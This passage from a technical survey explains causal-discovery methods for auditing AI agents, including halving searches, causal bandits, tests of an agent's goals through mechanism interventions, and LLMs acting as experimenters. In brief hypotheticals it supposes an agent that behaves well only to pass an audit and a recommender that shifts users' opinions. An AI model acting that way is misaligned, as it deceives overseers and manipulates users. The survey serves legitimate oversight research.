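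In an audit, the empty-set rule can permanently discard the refund's only parent. This happens if the auditor sets tone with a fair coin, because doing so leaves the original refund agent's overall refund rate unchanged.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml compared these rules with random choice on 300 simulated linear models of 12 variables. Each method ran for 50 rounds, with 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per round. They measured accuracy as the number of inputs in both the estimated and true sets of parents, divided by the number in either. The empty-set rule did best over a wide range of conditions, while random choice approached a perfect average score only near round 50. The advantage over random choice grew with sample size. False parents appeared in fewer than 1% of cases, as the method guarantees.

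The Markov rule did well at first but often stopped improving. If the regression missed a parent, the method never set that input and so never found it. Random choice doesn't have this problem, and it also overtook the empty-set rule in later rounds when the interventions were weaker and each round had only 10 observations. An auditor who can run many interventions might use the rules for the first few rounds and then also set the inputs they skipped.

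They also tested ABCD, a Bayesian method, with 1,000 rows of logs and 10 observations per intervention. ABCD was more accurate in the first few rounds, but its estimates still contained false parents after 50 rounds. Active invariant causal prediction often returned no parents at first, then approached a perfect score while keeping the chance of any false parent below the chosen 10% limit. ABCD is the better choice for an early look at an agent, while active invariant causal prediction is better for a finding that someone may have to defend.

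### Finding the inputs of a deterministic agent

A deterministic agent always takes the same action given the same inputs. In *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, Bshouty and Costa (2017) study how many queries it takes to learn a yes-or-no rule that uses at most d of its n yes-or-no inputs. They call an input relevant if the output depends directly on it.

If the auditor has one claim that the agent grants and one that it refuses, a halving search will find a relevant input:

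1. List the fields in which the two claims differ.
2. Make a hybrid by taking the granted claim and changing half of those fields to their values in the refused claim.
3. Submit the hybrid. If the agent refuses it, compare it with the granted claim from now on. If the agent grants it, compare it with the refused claim.
4. Repeat until the two claims differ in only one field.

Each query halves the number of fields in which the two claims differ, while keeping one claim granted and the other refused. With n = 1,000 fields, ten queries are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. When the claims differ in only one field, changing that field changes the decision, so it must be a parent.

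To find another parent, the auditor needs two claims that agree on all the parents found so far but lead to different decisions. Logs may contain such a pair. With such a pair, finding the next parent takes at most ten more queries. Finding all d parents takes about d × log₂ n queries.

If no suitable pair is available, finding one can take far more queries than the search itself. Suppose an agent refuses a claim only if ten particular binary fields have one particular combination of values. A random claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, and after 1,024 random claims there is a 37% chance that none has matched. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,700 claims. This is why the number of queries has to grow with 2^d for any method. Showing that there are no more parents to find takes more queries than any other part of the audit.

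An auditor may prefer to fix all the queries in advance, for example because a developer will run the whole batch overnight. This has a price, because the auditor can't use early answers to choose later queries. Ignoring constant factors, Bshouty and Costa's lower bounds for n = 1,000 are:

| Relevant inputs (d) | Queries chosen as answers arrive: d log₂ n + 2^d | Queries fixed in advance: 2^d log₂ n |
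|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 80 |
| 5 | 82 | 320 |
| 10 | 1,124 | 10,240 |

The best known methods for fixed queries may need up to d times as many queries as the last column lists. Only methods that choose some queries at random and accept a small chance of error can achieve the lower figures in the middle column. As a compromise, Bshouty and Costa give a method that makes its queries in two batches. It needs about d log n + d2^d queries, with the second term multiplied by a factor that grows slowly as the permitted chance of error shrinks.

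### When the agent acts partly at random

The refund agent departs from its usual decision 5% of the time, and one such departure could send a halving search into the wrong half. The auditor can submit each claim five times and go by the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five decisions are unusual:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

Each vote has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A search among 1,000 fields needs ten votes, plus one for each of the two starting claims, since a logged refund may itself have been unusual. These 12 votes take 60 runs, and the chance that any of them is wrong is about 1.4%.

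Weaker responses require many more runs. If the refund rates were 0.6 and 0.4, a majority vote of five runs would be wrong 32% of the time, and the auditor would need about 230 runs per vote to reduce this to 0.1%.

A hybrid claim may also have a refund rate near 0.5, so the majority vote could go either way. In that case, each half of the changed fields contains at least one parent. The auditor should then compare estimated refund rates instead of majority votes and continue with whichever half changes the rate more.

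### Searching among variables that influence each other

Halving works when the auditor can edit many fields at once. Sometimes they can set only one variable at a time, and other variables change in response. For example, changing the result of an early look-up may change an agent's later notes as well as its decision.

Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, give a search for this situation. A bandit problem is one in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. In a causal bandit, the options are interventions, and finding the reward's parents greatly reduces the number worth trying. If the reward has at most one parent, the search goes as follows:

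1. Pick a candidate at random and set it to different values.
2. Record which other variables change and whether the reward changes.
3. If the reward doesn't change, discard the candidate and everything that changed with it.
4. If the reward does change, search among the candidates that changed. If none of them is the parent, the variable just set is the parent.

For the refund agent, the reward is the refund and its parent is tone. If the auditor happens to pick tone first, one intervention is enough. If they pick damage, both tone and the refund rate change, so they set tone next and finish after two interventions. The average is 1.5 interventions.

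Konobeev and colleagues derive the exact average number of interventions for any graph. Let A(X) be the set containing X and everything upstream of it, and let P be the parent. Each variable X contributes 1/k to the average, where k is the number of variables that are either X itself or in exactly one of A(X) and A(P). For damage, the variables counted are damage and tone, so it contributes ½. For tone, only tone itself counts, so it contributes 1.

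The average number of interventions depends greatly on how the variables are connected. If 1,000 variables form a chain and the last is the parent, the average is 1 + ½ + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5. If none of the variables influences another, each intervention rules out only one candidate, and the average is (1,000 + 1)/2 = 500.5. Konobeev and colleagues prove that no method that sets one variable at a time can do better on average. An auditor who can edit several independent fields at once should therefore use halving, which needs about ten queries instead of 500.

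These figures count the variables set, and setting each one may require many runs. If there are several parents, the search repeats while holding the known parents fixed at each combination of their values. The search also assumes that setting an upstream variable visibly changes the reward. The heating agent whose target temperature had no total effect on its action violates this assumption.

### The cost of the whole graph and of hidden causes

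Finding every arrow can take many more interventions than finding one action's parents. Suppose an auditor learns from logs that each of ten variables is connected to all the others. Two variables next to each other in the true causal order have the same other causes and effects, so the auditor can find the direction of the arrow between them only by setting one of the two. The auditor must therefore set at least five of the ten variables, or at least 500 if there are 1,000.

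In *Universal Lower Bound for Causal Structure Learning with Interventions*, Porwal, Srivastava and Sinha (2022) prove a lower bound on the number of single-variable interventions needed to reveal the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. The bound can be calculated for any equivalence class, assuming no hidden causes, and it applies whether or not the auditor chooses each intervention after seeing earlier results. For every graph in the class, some set of at most twice that many interventions would reveal all the directions.

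Setting many variables in the same experiment reduces the number of experiments needed. Addanki and colleagues cite a result that, when there are no hidden causes, this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of colours needed to colour the graph so that no two connected variables share a colour. For 1,000 variables that are all connected to each other, that means about ten experiments.

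The auditor needs more experiments when there are hidden causes. To find every direct or indirect influence, each pair of variables needs one experiment that sets the first but not the second, and another that sets the second but not the first. Thirteen experiments are enough for 1,000 variables. There are 1,716 ways to choose six experiments out of 13, so the auditor can set each variable in a different combination of six.

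Recovering the direct arrows and the hidden causes as well can take far more. Addanki and colleagues show that, for some graphs with n variables, any plan fixed in advance needs on the order of n interventions. Limits on the graph's structure can help a great deal. An earlier method they describe needs on the order of

min(m log² n, L) + m² log n

interventions, where m is the largest number of neighbours any variable has and L is the length of the longest causal path. With 1,000 variables, three neighbours and paths of at most 20 steps, this comes to about 110, ignoring constants. But a single variable with 100 neighbours would make the formula's second term about 100,000. Addanki and colleagues' own bound instead depends on how many common effects of a particular kind lie between any two variables. If that number has a small fixed limit, their method needs at most on the order of n log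 n interventions, even if one variable has many neighbours.

An auditor studying a single action can usually avoid these difficulties by randomising every input in each run. The difficulties remain only for inputs the auditor can't set.

### Language models as experimenters

None of these methods can suggest a variable that the auditor hasn't listed. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) used GPT-4 to suggest variables. Their system takes a short description such as "two people bargaining over a mug", proposes an outcome and possible causes, creates language-model agents that differ in those causes, has them interact and fits a linear causal model to the results. Manning and colleagues wanted to learn about people, but their subjects were GPT-4 agents, so the experiments also show how such agents decide.

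The researchers tried four scenarios. The system chose the hypotheses for the mug sale and a bail hearing, and the researchers chose them for a job interview and an auction. In the mug sale, the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's attachment to the mug all affected whether a deal occurred. In the bail hearing, the system had suggested that the number of cases the judge had already heard would matter, but it didn't. Of the causes tested in the interview, which was for a job as a lawyer, only passing the bar exam mattered, and the candidate's height and the interviewer's friendliness had no effect.

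Manning and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the results without running the experiments. It usually got the direction of an effect right, but its estimates were on average 13.2 times too large, and it overestimated 10 of the 12 effects. When they gave it a causal model fitted to the other auction results, the mean squared error of its price predictions fell to a sixth. The agents also ran on GPT-4, so the experiments were still needed even when the same model was predicting its own behaviour.

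The system didn't automatically move from one experiment to the next. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. The language model enters a simulated laboratory where a hidden structural causal model determines the properties of crystals, including their resonance frequency. It sees some earlier measurements, may change one property of a test crystal at a time, and then must predict the frequency of a second crystal. At every step it also states its current causal graph and equation. *CausaLab* generates a new causal model for each task, so remembered facts about real crystals don't help.

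In tasks with six variables, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting obtained these results:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Accuracy of the graph (F₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and its own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

F₁ combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are reported, and a perfect score is 1. Given only observations, the model predicted well using a largely wrong graph. An auditor should therefore not accept a language model's causal account of an agent just because the model predicts the agent's behaviour well.

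Yang and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. Its predictions on four-variable tasks improved from 48% to 90% correct, but its graphs became less accurate.

Many failures came from stopping too early. In the four- and five-variable tasks, both successful and failed runs used only about half of the permitted interventions, but the failed runs often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted data already collected. Making GPT-5-mini check its final hypothesis against all the data raised its success rate on the four-variable tasks from 48% to 60%. Newer models may well do better, but the check is worth keeping because it takes so little extra work.

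*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for why LLMs fail at causal discovery without interventions. Its theorem covers predictors that compare a new case with earlier ones using a fixed measure of similarity. If two cases have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, the predictor's scores for them can differ by at most a constant times √(2δ). Two long lists of correlations may differ in only a few words but come from different graphs, so such a predictor can't reliably tell them apart. The theorem applies to fine-tuned language models only if training barely changes their internal features, which is a strong assumption.

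Their alternative has a language model propose eight candidate graphs. A separate program then chooses the question of the form "does B change if we set A?" with the highest expected information gain. The language model answers it three times, and the program takes the majority answer. The program multiplies the probability of each graph that predicted this answer by 0.9 and the probability of every other graph by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

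On Corr2Cause, a benchmark where models must judge which causal claims follow from a list of correlations, this procedure raised GLM-5.1's F₁ score from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100. The score of the much smaller LLaMA-7B rose from 26.8 to 72.6. On a new benchmark with 7 to 24 variables, GLM-5.1 reached 83.2% accuracy with the procedure, compared with 52.2% for a small model fine-tuned on the task. But the correct answer to every question in the new benchmark is "no", so always answering "no" would score 100%.

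The paper's "interventions" are questions to the same language model, not experiments, and the model receives no new data. The results are therefore less informative about real experiments than the title suggests. If the model wrongly answers that damage affects refunds directly, it may repeat that answer every time, and the program will count each repetition as new evidence. The paper's main example is also mistaken in treating a chain A → B → C and a fork A ← B → C as distinguishable from their correlations, since both belong to the same equivalence class, like the chain and fork in the refund example.

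An auditor can use the same procedure but replace the questions with real runs of the agent. Each run on a calm claim with damage changes the odds between "reads damage" and "reads tone" by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Errors in separate runs are independent if the agent starts afresh each time.

### Whether a language model may supply arrows

Researchers disagree about how much a language model's answers should influence the graph. Some methods ask a model directly which of two variables causes the other. Others turn its answers into prior probabilities or into fixed constraints on the search.

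Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, oppose all of these uses. They argue that language models learn associations between words, that irrelevant details such as word order affect their causal judgements, and that some good published results come from prompts that contain the answer. They would still let a model guide the search, for example by suggesting a starting graph, provided that a statistical score or test determines which graph is chosen.

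*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lets agents inspect data, explain methods and run the software a user has selected, but keeps them out of the search itself. Its main concern is that if agents took part, nobody could tell afterwards whether an arrow came from the data, from common belief or from a hallucination. It also warns about small decisions, such as an agent silently dropping a variable or adjusting a threshold until an expected result appears.

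Roy and Parbhoo present their procedure as consistent with Wu and colleagues' restriction because a separate program selects the graph. This is hard to accept, since that program's only evidence is the language model's answers.

A language model's wrong opinion does harm when the data can't correct it. Suppose the model is 99% sure that the refund agent reads damage, when it actually reads tone. In the BIC comparison on 1,000 ordinary claims, tone led damage by about 206 points. The model's opinion adds only ln 99 ≈ 4.6 points to damage, too few to change the result. But if tone and damage agree in every claim, both explain the decisions equally well, and the auditor would report damage with 99% confidence based on the opinion alone.

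Experiments quickly correct a wrong opinion. If the auditor submits damaged, calm claims and the agent refuses them, the probability that the agent reads damage falls from 99% to 84% after one refusal, 22% after two and 1.4% after three. The wrong opinion adds about two runs. A fixed constraint is worse, because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a graph once the auditor has set it to zero.

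It therefore seems reasonable for an auditor who can run experiments to use a language model's suggestions as disclosed prior probabilities, or just to decide what to test first. The objections from Wu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues are much stronger when the auditor has only logs, because the model's suggestions matter most where the data can't correct them. Even a language model that only assists can affect the result if it lists the variables to consider and omits the one the agent responds to.

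## Testing what an agent is trying to achieve

An auditor can know every input an agent responds to and still not know what the agent is trying to achieve. The refund agent grants 95% of angry claims and 5% of calm ones. Its developers may have trained it to earn good ratings, which angry customers give only after a refund. Or they may have trained it to keep conversations short, and angry customers keep arguing until they get a refund. Either kind of training could produce this exact policy, so no edit to the agent's inputs could show which one did.

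A change in the world can show what an agent is trying to achieve, if training continues afterwards. Suppose the shop installs a chat window that closes every conversation after one minute. Refunds then no longer shorten conversations, so training for short conversations stops favouring refunds, while training for ratings still favours them. This is a *mechanism intervention*, which changes how part of the world works in a way the agent or its training can respond to.

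### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues build a test of aims from such interventions. In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it lands on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

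0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left finds it with probability 0.30. Changing the ice or the cheese changes these numbers:

| Change to the world | Going right | Going left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both of these changes | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A coin decides whether the mouse finds cheese | 0.50 | 0.50 |
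| A coin decides where the mouse lands | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left after either of the first two changes, once it has had enough trials to learn about the change. Moving the cheese in a single trial is an ordinary intervention, like editing one refund claim, and gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

The ordinary causal graph is choice → position → cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism node* for each variable, which represents how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the iciness of the floor, and the mechanism for finding cheese is where the cheese usually lies. The policy changes with the iciness and the cheese's usual location, so arrows run from both of those mechanisms to the policy.

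Kenton and colleagues define an agent by this kind of adaptation. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### Separating goals from means

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. To express this, Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

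- The mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W when W no longer affects anything else.
- The mechanism of V stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

The first condition separates goals from means. If a coin decides whether the mouse finds cheese, the mouse's position no longer matters and it has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from the ice to the policy is not terminal. Finding cheese has no further effects in this graph to cut off, so the arrow from the cheese to the policy meets the condition. The second condition excludes changes that aren't made for the sake of their results. If a coin decides where the mouse lands, the mouse's choice has no effect, so a mouse that had been adapting to get cheese should stop adapting.

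Two algorithms turn these conditions into a procedure. The first finds the arrows:

1. Run the leave-one-out test on all variables and mechanisms together.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, cut W off from its effects. Mark the arrow as terminal if V's mechanism still responds to W's.
3. Cut V off from its effects instead. Remove the mark if V's mechanism still responds.

The second algorithm labels the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, then V is a decision and W is a utility, something the agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

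The auditor of the refund agent could use this to test whether short conversations are a goal of the training. Suppose customers give better ratings after short conversations. The auditor makes ratings random in a simulator and retrains the agent there twice, once with refunds that shorten conversations and once with refunds that lengthen them. If the two policies differ, short conversations are a goal; if they don't, short conversations were probably only a means to good ratings.

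The labels depend on which variables the auditor lists. If the graph left out ratings, the length of the conversation would have no further effects to cut, so the algorithm would label it a utility. Similarly, if an agent behaves well in order to pass the audit and the graph leaves out the audit's verdict, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent's goal is to please customers.

Kenton and colleagues also use mechanism nodes to question a proposed safety measure for content recommenders. Recommenders may push users towards extreme opinions because such users' clicks are easier to predict. The measure would reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the ordinary graph, the recommender then appears to gain nothing by changing opinions. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how content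 sways people changes the predicted clicks and therefore the recommender's policy, so the recommender would still be adapting to its influence on people.

### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together return the correct graph under five assumptions. In plain words:

1. Each agent's decisions can affect its own goals, and separate agents have separate goals.
2. Every agent responds optimally to every mechanism intervention.
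3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
5. The auditor can make any variable follow any rule based on its parents.

The assumption that the agent responds optimally is the hardest to accept for a trained agent. Even a perfectly rational mouse won't respond to every change. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still finds it with probability 0.55, so the best choice stays the same. The auditor has to make a change large enough to reverse the best choice, and training has to last long enough for the agent to learn the reversal. With success rates of 0.70 and 0.30, about 20 tries in each direction give an 80% chance of a significant difference. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it takes about 390 tries in each direction. If training stopped earlier, the agent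 might not adapt, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the cheese was not its goal.

Testing every possible rule can take many training runs, even in a simulator. The mouse's position can depend on its choice in four ways (always left, always right, as chosen, or the opposite), and finding cheese can depend on position in four ways, so checking every combination takes 16 training runs. A variable with three yes-or-no parents has 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Outside a simulator, an auditor can't impose most of them. For example, a shop can't make its real customers prefer refusals to refunds. For a large language model, even one full training run is usually beyond an auditor's budget.

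Ties between policies are common because the test creates them. When a coin flip determines where the mouse lands, every policy is equally good, and neural networks that start from different random weights may settle on different ones. An auditor who trains one network per setting could mistake this difference for a response to the cheese. Training several networks per setting and comparing the range of policies reduces that risk.

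The other two assumptions cause less trouble. If a human and a robot share one goal, the algorithm wrongly treats them as a single agent, and it would do the same with a team of agents trained on a common reward. An auditor who knows how many agents there are can correct this. The fourth assumption is close to a definition. If the shop's manager rewrites the complaint form whenever refunds rise, the algorithm will label the form a decision, which is reasonable because the manager decides what the form says.

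Weaker conditions are enough if the auditor only wants to avoid missing a decision. The graph must include one of the agent's goals or a step on the way to it, and the auditor must be able to make a change that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. The algorithm then finds every such decision but may also label other variables as decisions.

### Frozen policies and models that adapt in context

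If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They treat trained agents the same way. A finished policy normally has fixed weights and cannot adapt, but its training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

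A trained policy can pursue a different goal from the one its training process selects for. The gridworld agent that followed the floor was trained to reach the reward. If researchers changed where the reward usually lay and retrained the agent, its policy would change, and the algorithm would correctly label the reward as the goal of the training. But the finished policy would still follow the floor, even when that led it away from the reward. An auditor who wants to predict the policy's behaviour therefore has to test the policy directly, as well as the training process.

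A language model can adapt while its weights stay fixed, because it can read about a change in its context or see the results of its earlier actions there. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, such a model can be an agent in its own right, and the auditor can replace retraining with text. For the refund agent, three notes would help to separate the two possible aims:

| Note to the agent | If it aims at good ratings | If it aims at short conversations |
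|---|---|---|
| Refunds now lead to worse ratings but don't affect the length of conversations | Fewer refunds | No change |
| Refunds now lead to longer conversations but don't affect ratings | No change | Fewer refunds |
| Ratings have fallen, whatever the agent decides | No change | No change |

The third note tests the second condition for a terminal arrow. If it also reduces refunds, the agent is responding to the mention of bad ratings rather than to the consequences of its decisions. Even if it doesn't, the agent may be taking the first note as a hint that the shop wants fewer refunds, in which case its aim is to do what the shop wants. The auditor could check this by adding that the shop no longer cares about ratings.

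### Recovering a causal model from decisions alone

An agent can adapt well only if it knows something about how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, formalize this for an agent that makes one decision, with utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing or flipping a variable, and the agent learns what changed. Its *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision.

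If the agent has no regret under any such change or random mixture of changes, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The theorem covers almost all environments in which no single policy is always best, but it assumes that the decision does not influence the environment. A later paper cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends the result to decisions that do influence the environment.

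The proof doubles as a discovery algorithm that observes nothing but decisions. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients with two diseases, X and Y, that nobody can observe directly. In a version with invented numbers, the drug is worth 0.6 to a patient with Y and −0.4 to anyone else. An auditor with a simulated doctor wants to know whether X causes Y:

1. The auditor gives X to a share q of the patients and cures the rest of both diseases. The doctor knows q but not who is in which group.
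2. If y is the probability that a patient given X has Y, the drug is worth 0.6qy − 0.4(1 − qy) = qy − 0.4 on average. The auditor raises q until the doctor starts to prescribe it. If this happens at q = 0.5, then y = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.
3. The auditor repeats the experiment but cures the first group of X instead. If the doctor now switches at q = 0.8, then y = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

X raises the probability of Y from 0.5 to 0.8, so X causes Y. The auditor learned this without measuring either disease.

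Regret makes the switching point less precise. If the doctor's regret can be up to 0.04, the first switch is compatible with any y from 0.72 to 0.88 and the second with any y from 0.45 to 0.55. These ranges don't overlap, so the arrow is still certain. If regret can be up to 0.10, the ranges widen to 0.60 to 1.00 and 0.38 to 0.63. They now overlap, so X might have no effect, and Richens and Everitt's method leaves the arrow out. The method therefore misses weak causes but adds no false ones. When regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it.

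They tested a simple version on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow between them in a random direction. When the regret could be up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the program found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The error rate appeared to grow more slowly than the regret. However, the simulated agent made mistakes only by choosing at random when the worse decision's regret was within the limit. A trained agent's mistakes may be systematic, as they would be if it always ignored one disease.

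The calculation also uses the values 0.6 and −0.4, so the auditor must already know what the doctor is trying to achieve. The method uses an agent's decisions and goal to recover what the agent knows, and it cannot recover the goal as well.

### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The agent chooses between two goals with its first action. For example, the auditor might ask a sales agent to make 100 offers and aim for either at most k acceptances or more than k. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, its policy implies that customers accept about 30% of offers.

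Suppose the agent can pursue up to n subgoals in sequence and its chance of success is at most a fraction δ below the best possible. The error in an estimated probability p is then at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11 for n = 50 and 0.03 for n = 500. Richens and colleagues tested the idea in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

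The original proof requires an agent that never acts at random and sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, which brings the result closer to language-model agents. For agents that act at random, the result requires δ to be below one half.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only ever has to achieve the immediate result of its next action, its policy need not contain any information about how the environment works. This could apply to a refund agent that handles each claim in one step. An agent can also succeed at new goals without knowing the causal arrows between variables that change at the same moment, but it needs to know them to succeed in new environments. An auditor who wants to find those arrows should therefore change the environment.

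In laboratory tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 made accurate predictions from a largely wrong graph. This does not contradict these theorems, because the crystal whose frequency it had to predict followed the same mechanism as the crystals it had already seen, so the task did not require it to adapt.

### How little ordinary behaviour reveals

Auditors often have to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much auditors can infer this way. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility and is right about the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment.

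Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. High blood pressure, which occurs in 40% of patients, also affects recovery. Hospitals now want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure a second drug always keeps high. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the AI might have learned. Both fit all the existing data perfectly, but they disagree about the new patients:

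| | Recovery with A | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B, and one with the second will choose A. We can't tell from an AI's past decisions which model it has.

Sometimes the data do settle the matter. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the auditor can be sure that it won't choose A exactly when

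P(high pressure and recovery, with B) + P(high pressure and no recovery, with A) > 1.

Only 40% of patients here have high blood pressure, so each term is at most 0.4 and the sum can't exceed 0.8. No results among those patients could therefore rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had high blood pressure, strong results could rule one out. Data from several environments also narrow the range of possible behaviour.

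Other, more discouraging results show that an AI's past behaviour rules out nothing if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how. We also can't tell from its behaviour whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

A hidden goal widens the uncertainty further. In the original example, B's advantage over A in the AI's estimate could be as low as −0.40. If the AI instead optimises its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure is good, the advantage could be as low as −0.64. If the auditor knows nothing about how the two measures are related, it could be as low as −1, the lowest possible value.

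These limits are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem because the theorem uses decisions under every possible change, while Bellot and colleagues use decisions from only one environment or a few. An auditor who is worried about a particular change should therefore test the agent under that change whenever possible.

### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran experiments that come close to the test for terminal arrows. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, walk through gridworlds to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text, and its instructions explained what keys and doors do. The researchers used three layouts with a key:

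| Layout | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| No door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | 67.3% | 71.4% |

The key has no use once the door is removed, so the drop from 100% to 17% suggests that the key was mainly a means of reaching the goal. But the key still seemed to attract the model a little. Without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards it. With two equal paths, a model whose choices didn't depend on the key and that favoured neither path would pick it up about half the time. A useful next step would be to move the key around a grid without a door and see whether the detours follow it.

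The model's main aim was more stable. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to how well it moved. It made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls, but probably because it was less able to solve them, not because its aim had changed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates ability from aim by measuring a model's abilities on subtasks, then checking how fully it uses them in the whole task.

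Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. A wrong move can therefore come from a mistaken belief about where the goal is, but an auditor who saw only the moves could think the model had a different aim.

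## How well discovery has worked on known systems and on trained agents

Most discovery methods come with a proof that they find the right causal graph if certain assumptions hold and the data are unlimited. Real data rarely meet those conditions exactly. To learn how much this matters, researchers run the methods on systems whose causal graph they already know and compare the output with that graph.

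### How to check a recovered graph

An auditor who wants to find the parents of one action needs to know a method's *precision*, the share of reported parents that are real, and its *recall*, the share of real parents that it reports. Suppose an agent has ten inputs and responds to three of them, and a method names four inputs, of which two are real parents. Its precision is 2/4 = 0.50, its recall is 2/3 ≈ 0.67, and F₁, which combines them, is 0.57. The share of inputs classified correctly would be a poor substitute, because it is 7/10 both for this method and for one that never names any input.

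A false parent may lead developers to repair an input that the agent ignores, while a missed parent leaves a dependence undetected.

Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, list two further measures that are popular for whole graphs. The *structural Hamming distance* counts the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the recovered graph into the true one. The *structural intervention distance* counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the recovered graph gives a wrong answer about how setting the first affects the second. Here are both measures for two wrong graphs of the refund agent, whose true graph is damage → tone → refund:

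| Recovered graph | Hamming distance | Intervention distance | Precision on the refund's parents | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| damage ← tone → refund | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The true graph plus damage → refund | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first graph wrongly implies that setting damage changes neither tone nor refunds, and that setting tone changes damage. It still has the right parent for the refund. The second graph includes a false parent but has a perfect intervention distance because, with enough data, the estimated strength of the extra arrow would be zero. A published score for a whole graph is therefore a poor measure of how well a method finds the parents of one action.

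If nobody knows the true graph, researchers can hold back some experimental results and check whether the discovered graph predicts them. Suppose an auditor uses the shop's logs to fit two models, one with tone as the only parent of the refund decision and one with damage as the only parent. Both models correctly predict that future customers with damaged goods will get refunds 86% of the time, as long as customers write as they always have. For a calm customer with damaged goods, the first model predicts a refund rate of 5% and the second predicts 86%. The held-back experiments need to include such cases, or a wrong graph may pass.

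Researchers can also build agents with known dependences. They can randomise an input during training, so that the agent gains nothing by using it. Hiding the input from the agent is more reliable, because a network that receives a random input may still react to it slightly.

### Simulated data that give away the answer

Most published tests use simulated data. Researchers generate a random graph, simulate each variable from its parents plus noise, and compare the method's output with that graph. Chevalley and colleagues warn that such data tend to match the assumptions of the method being tested.

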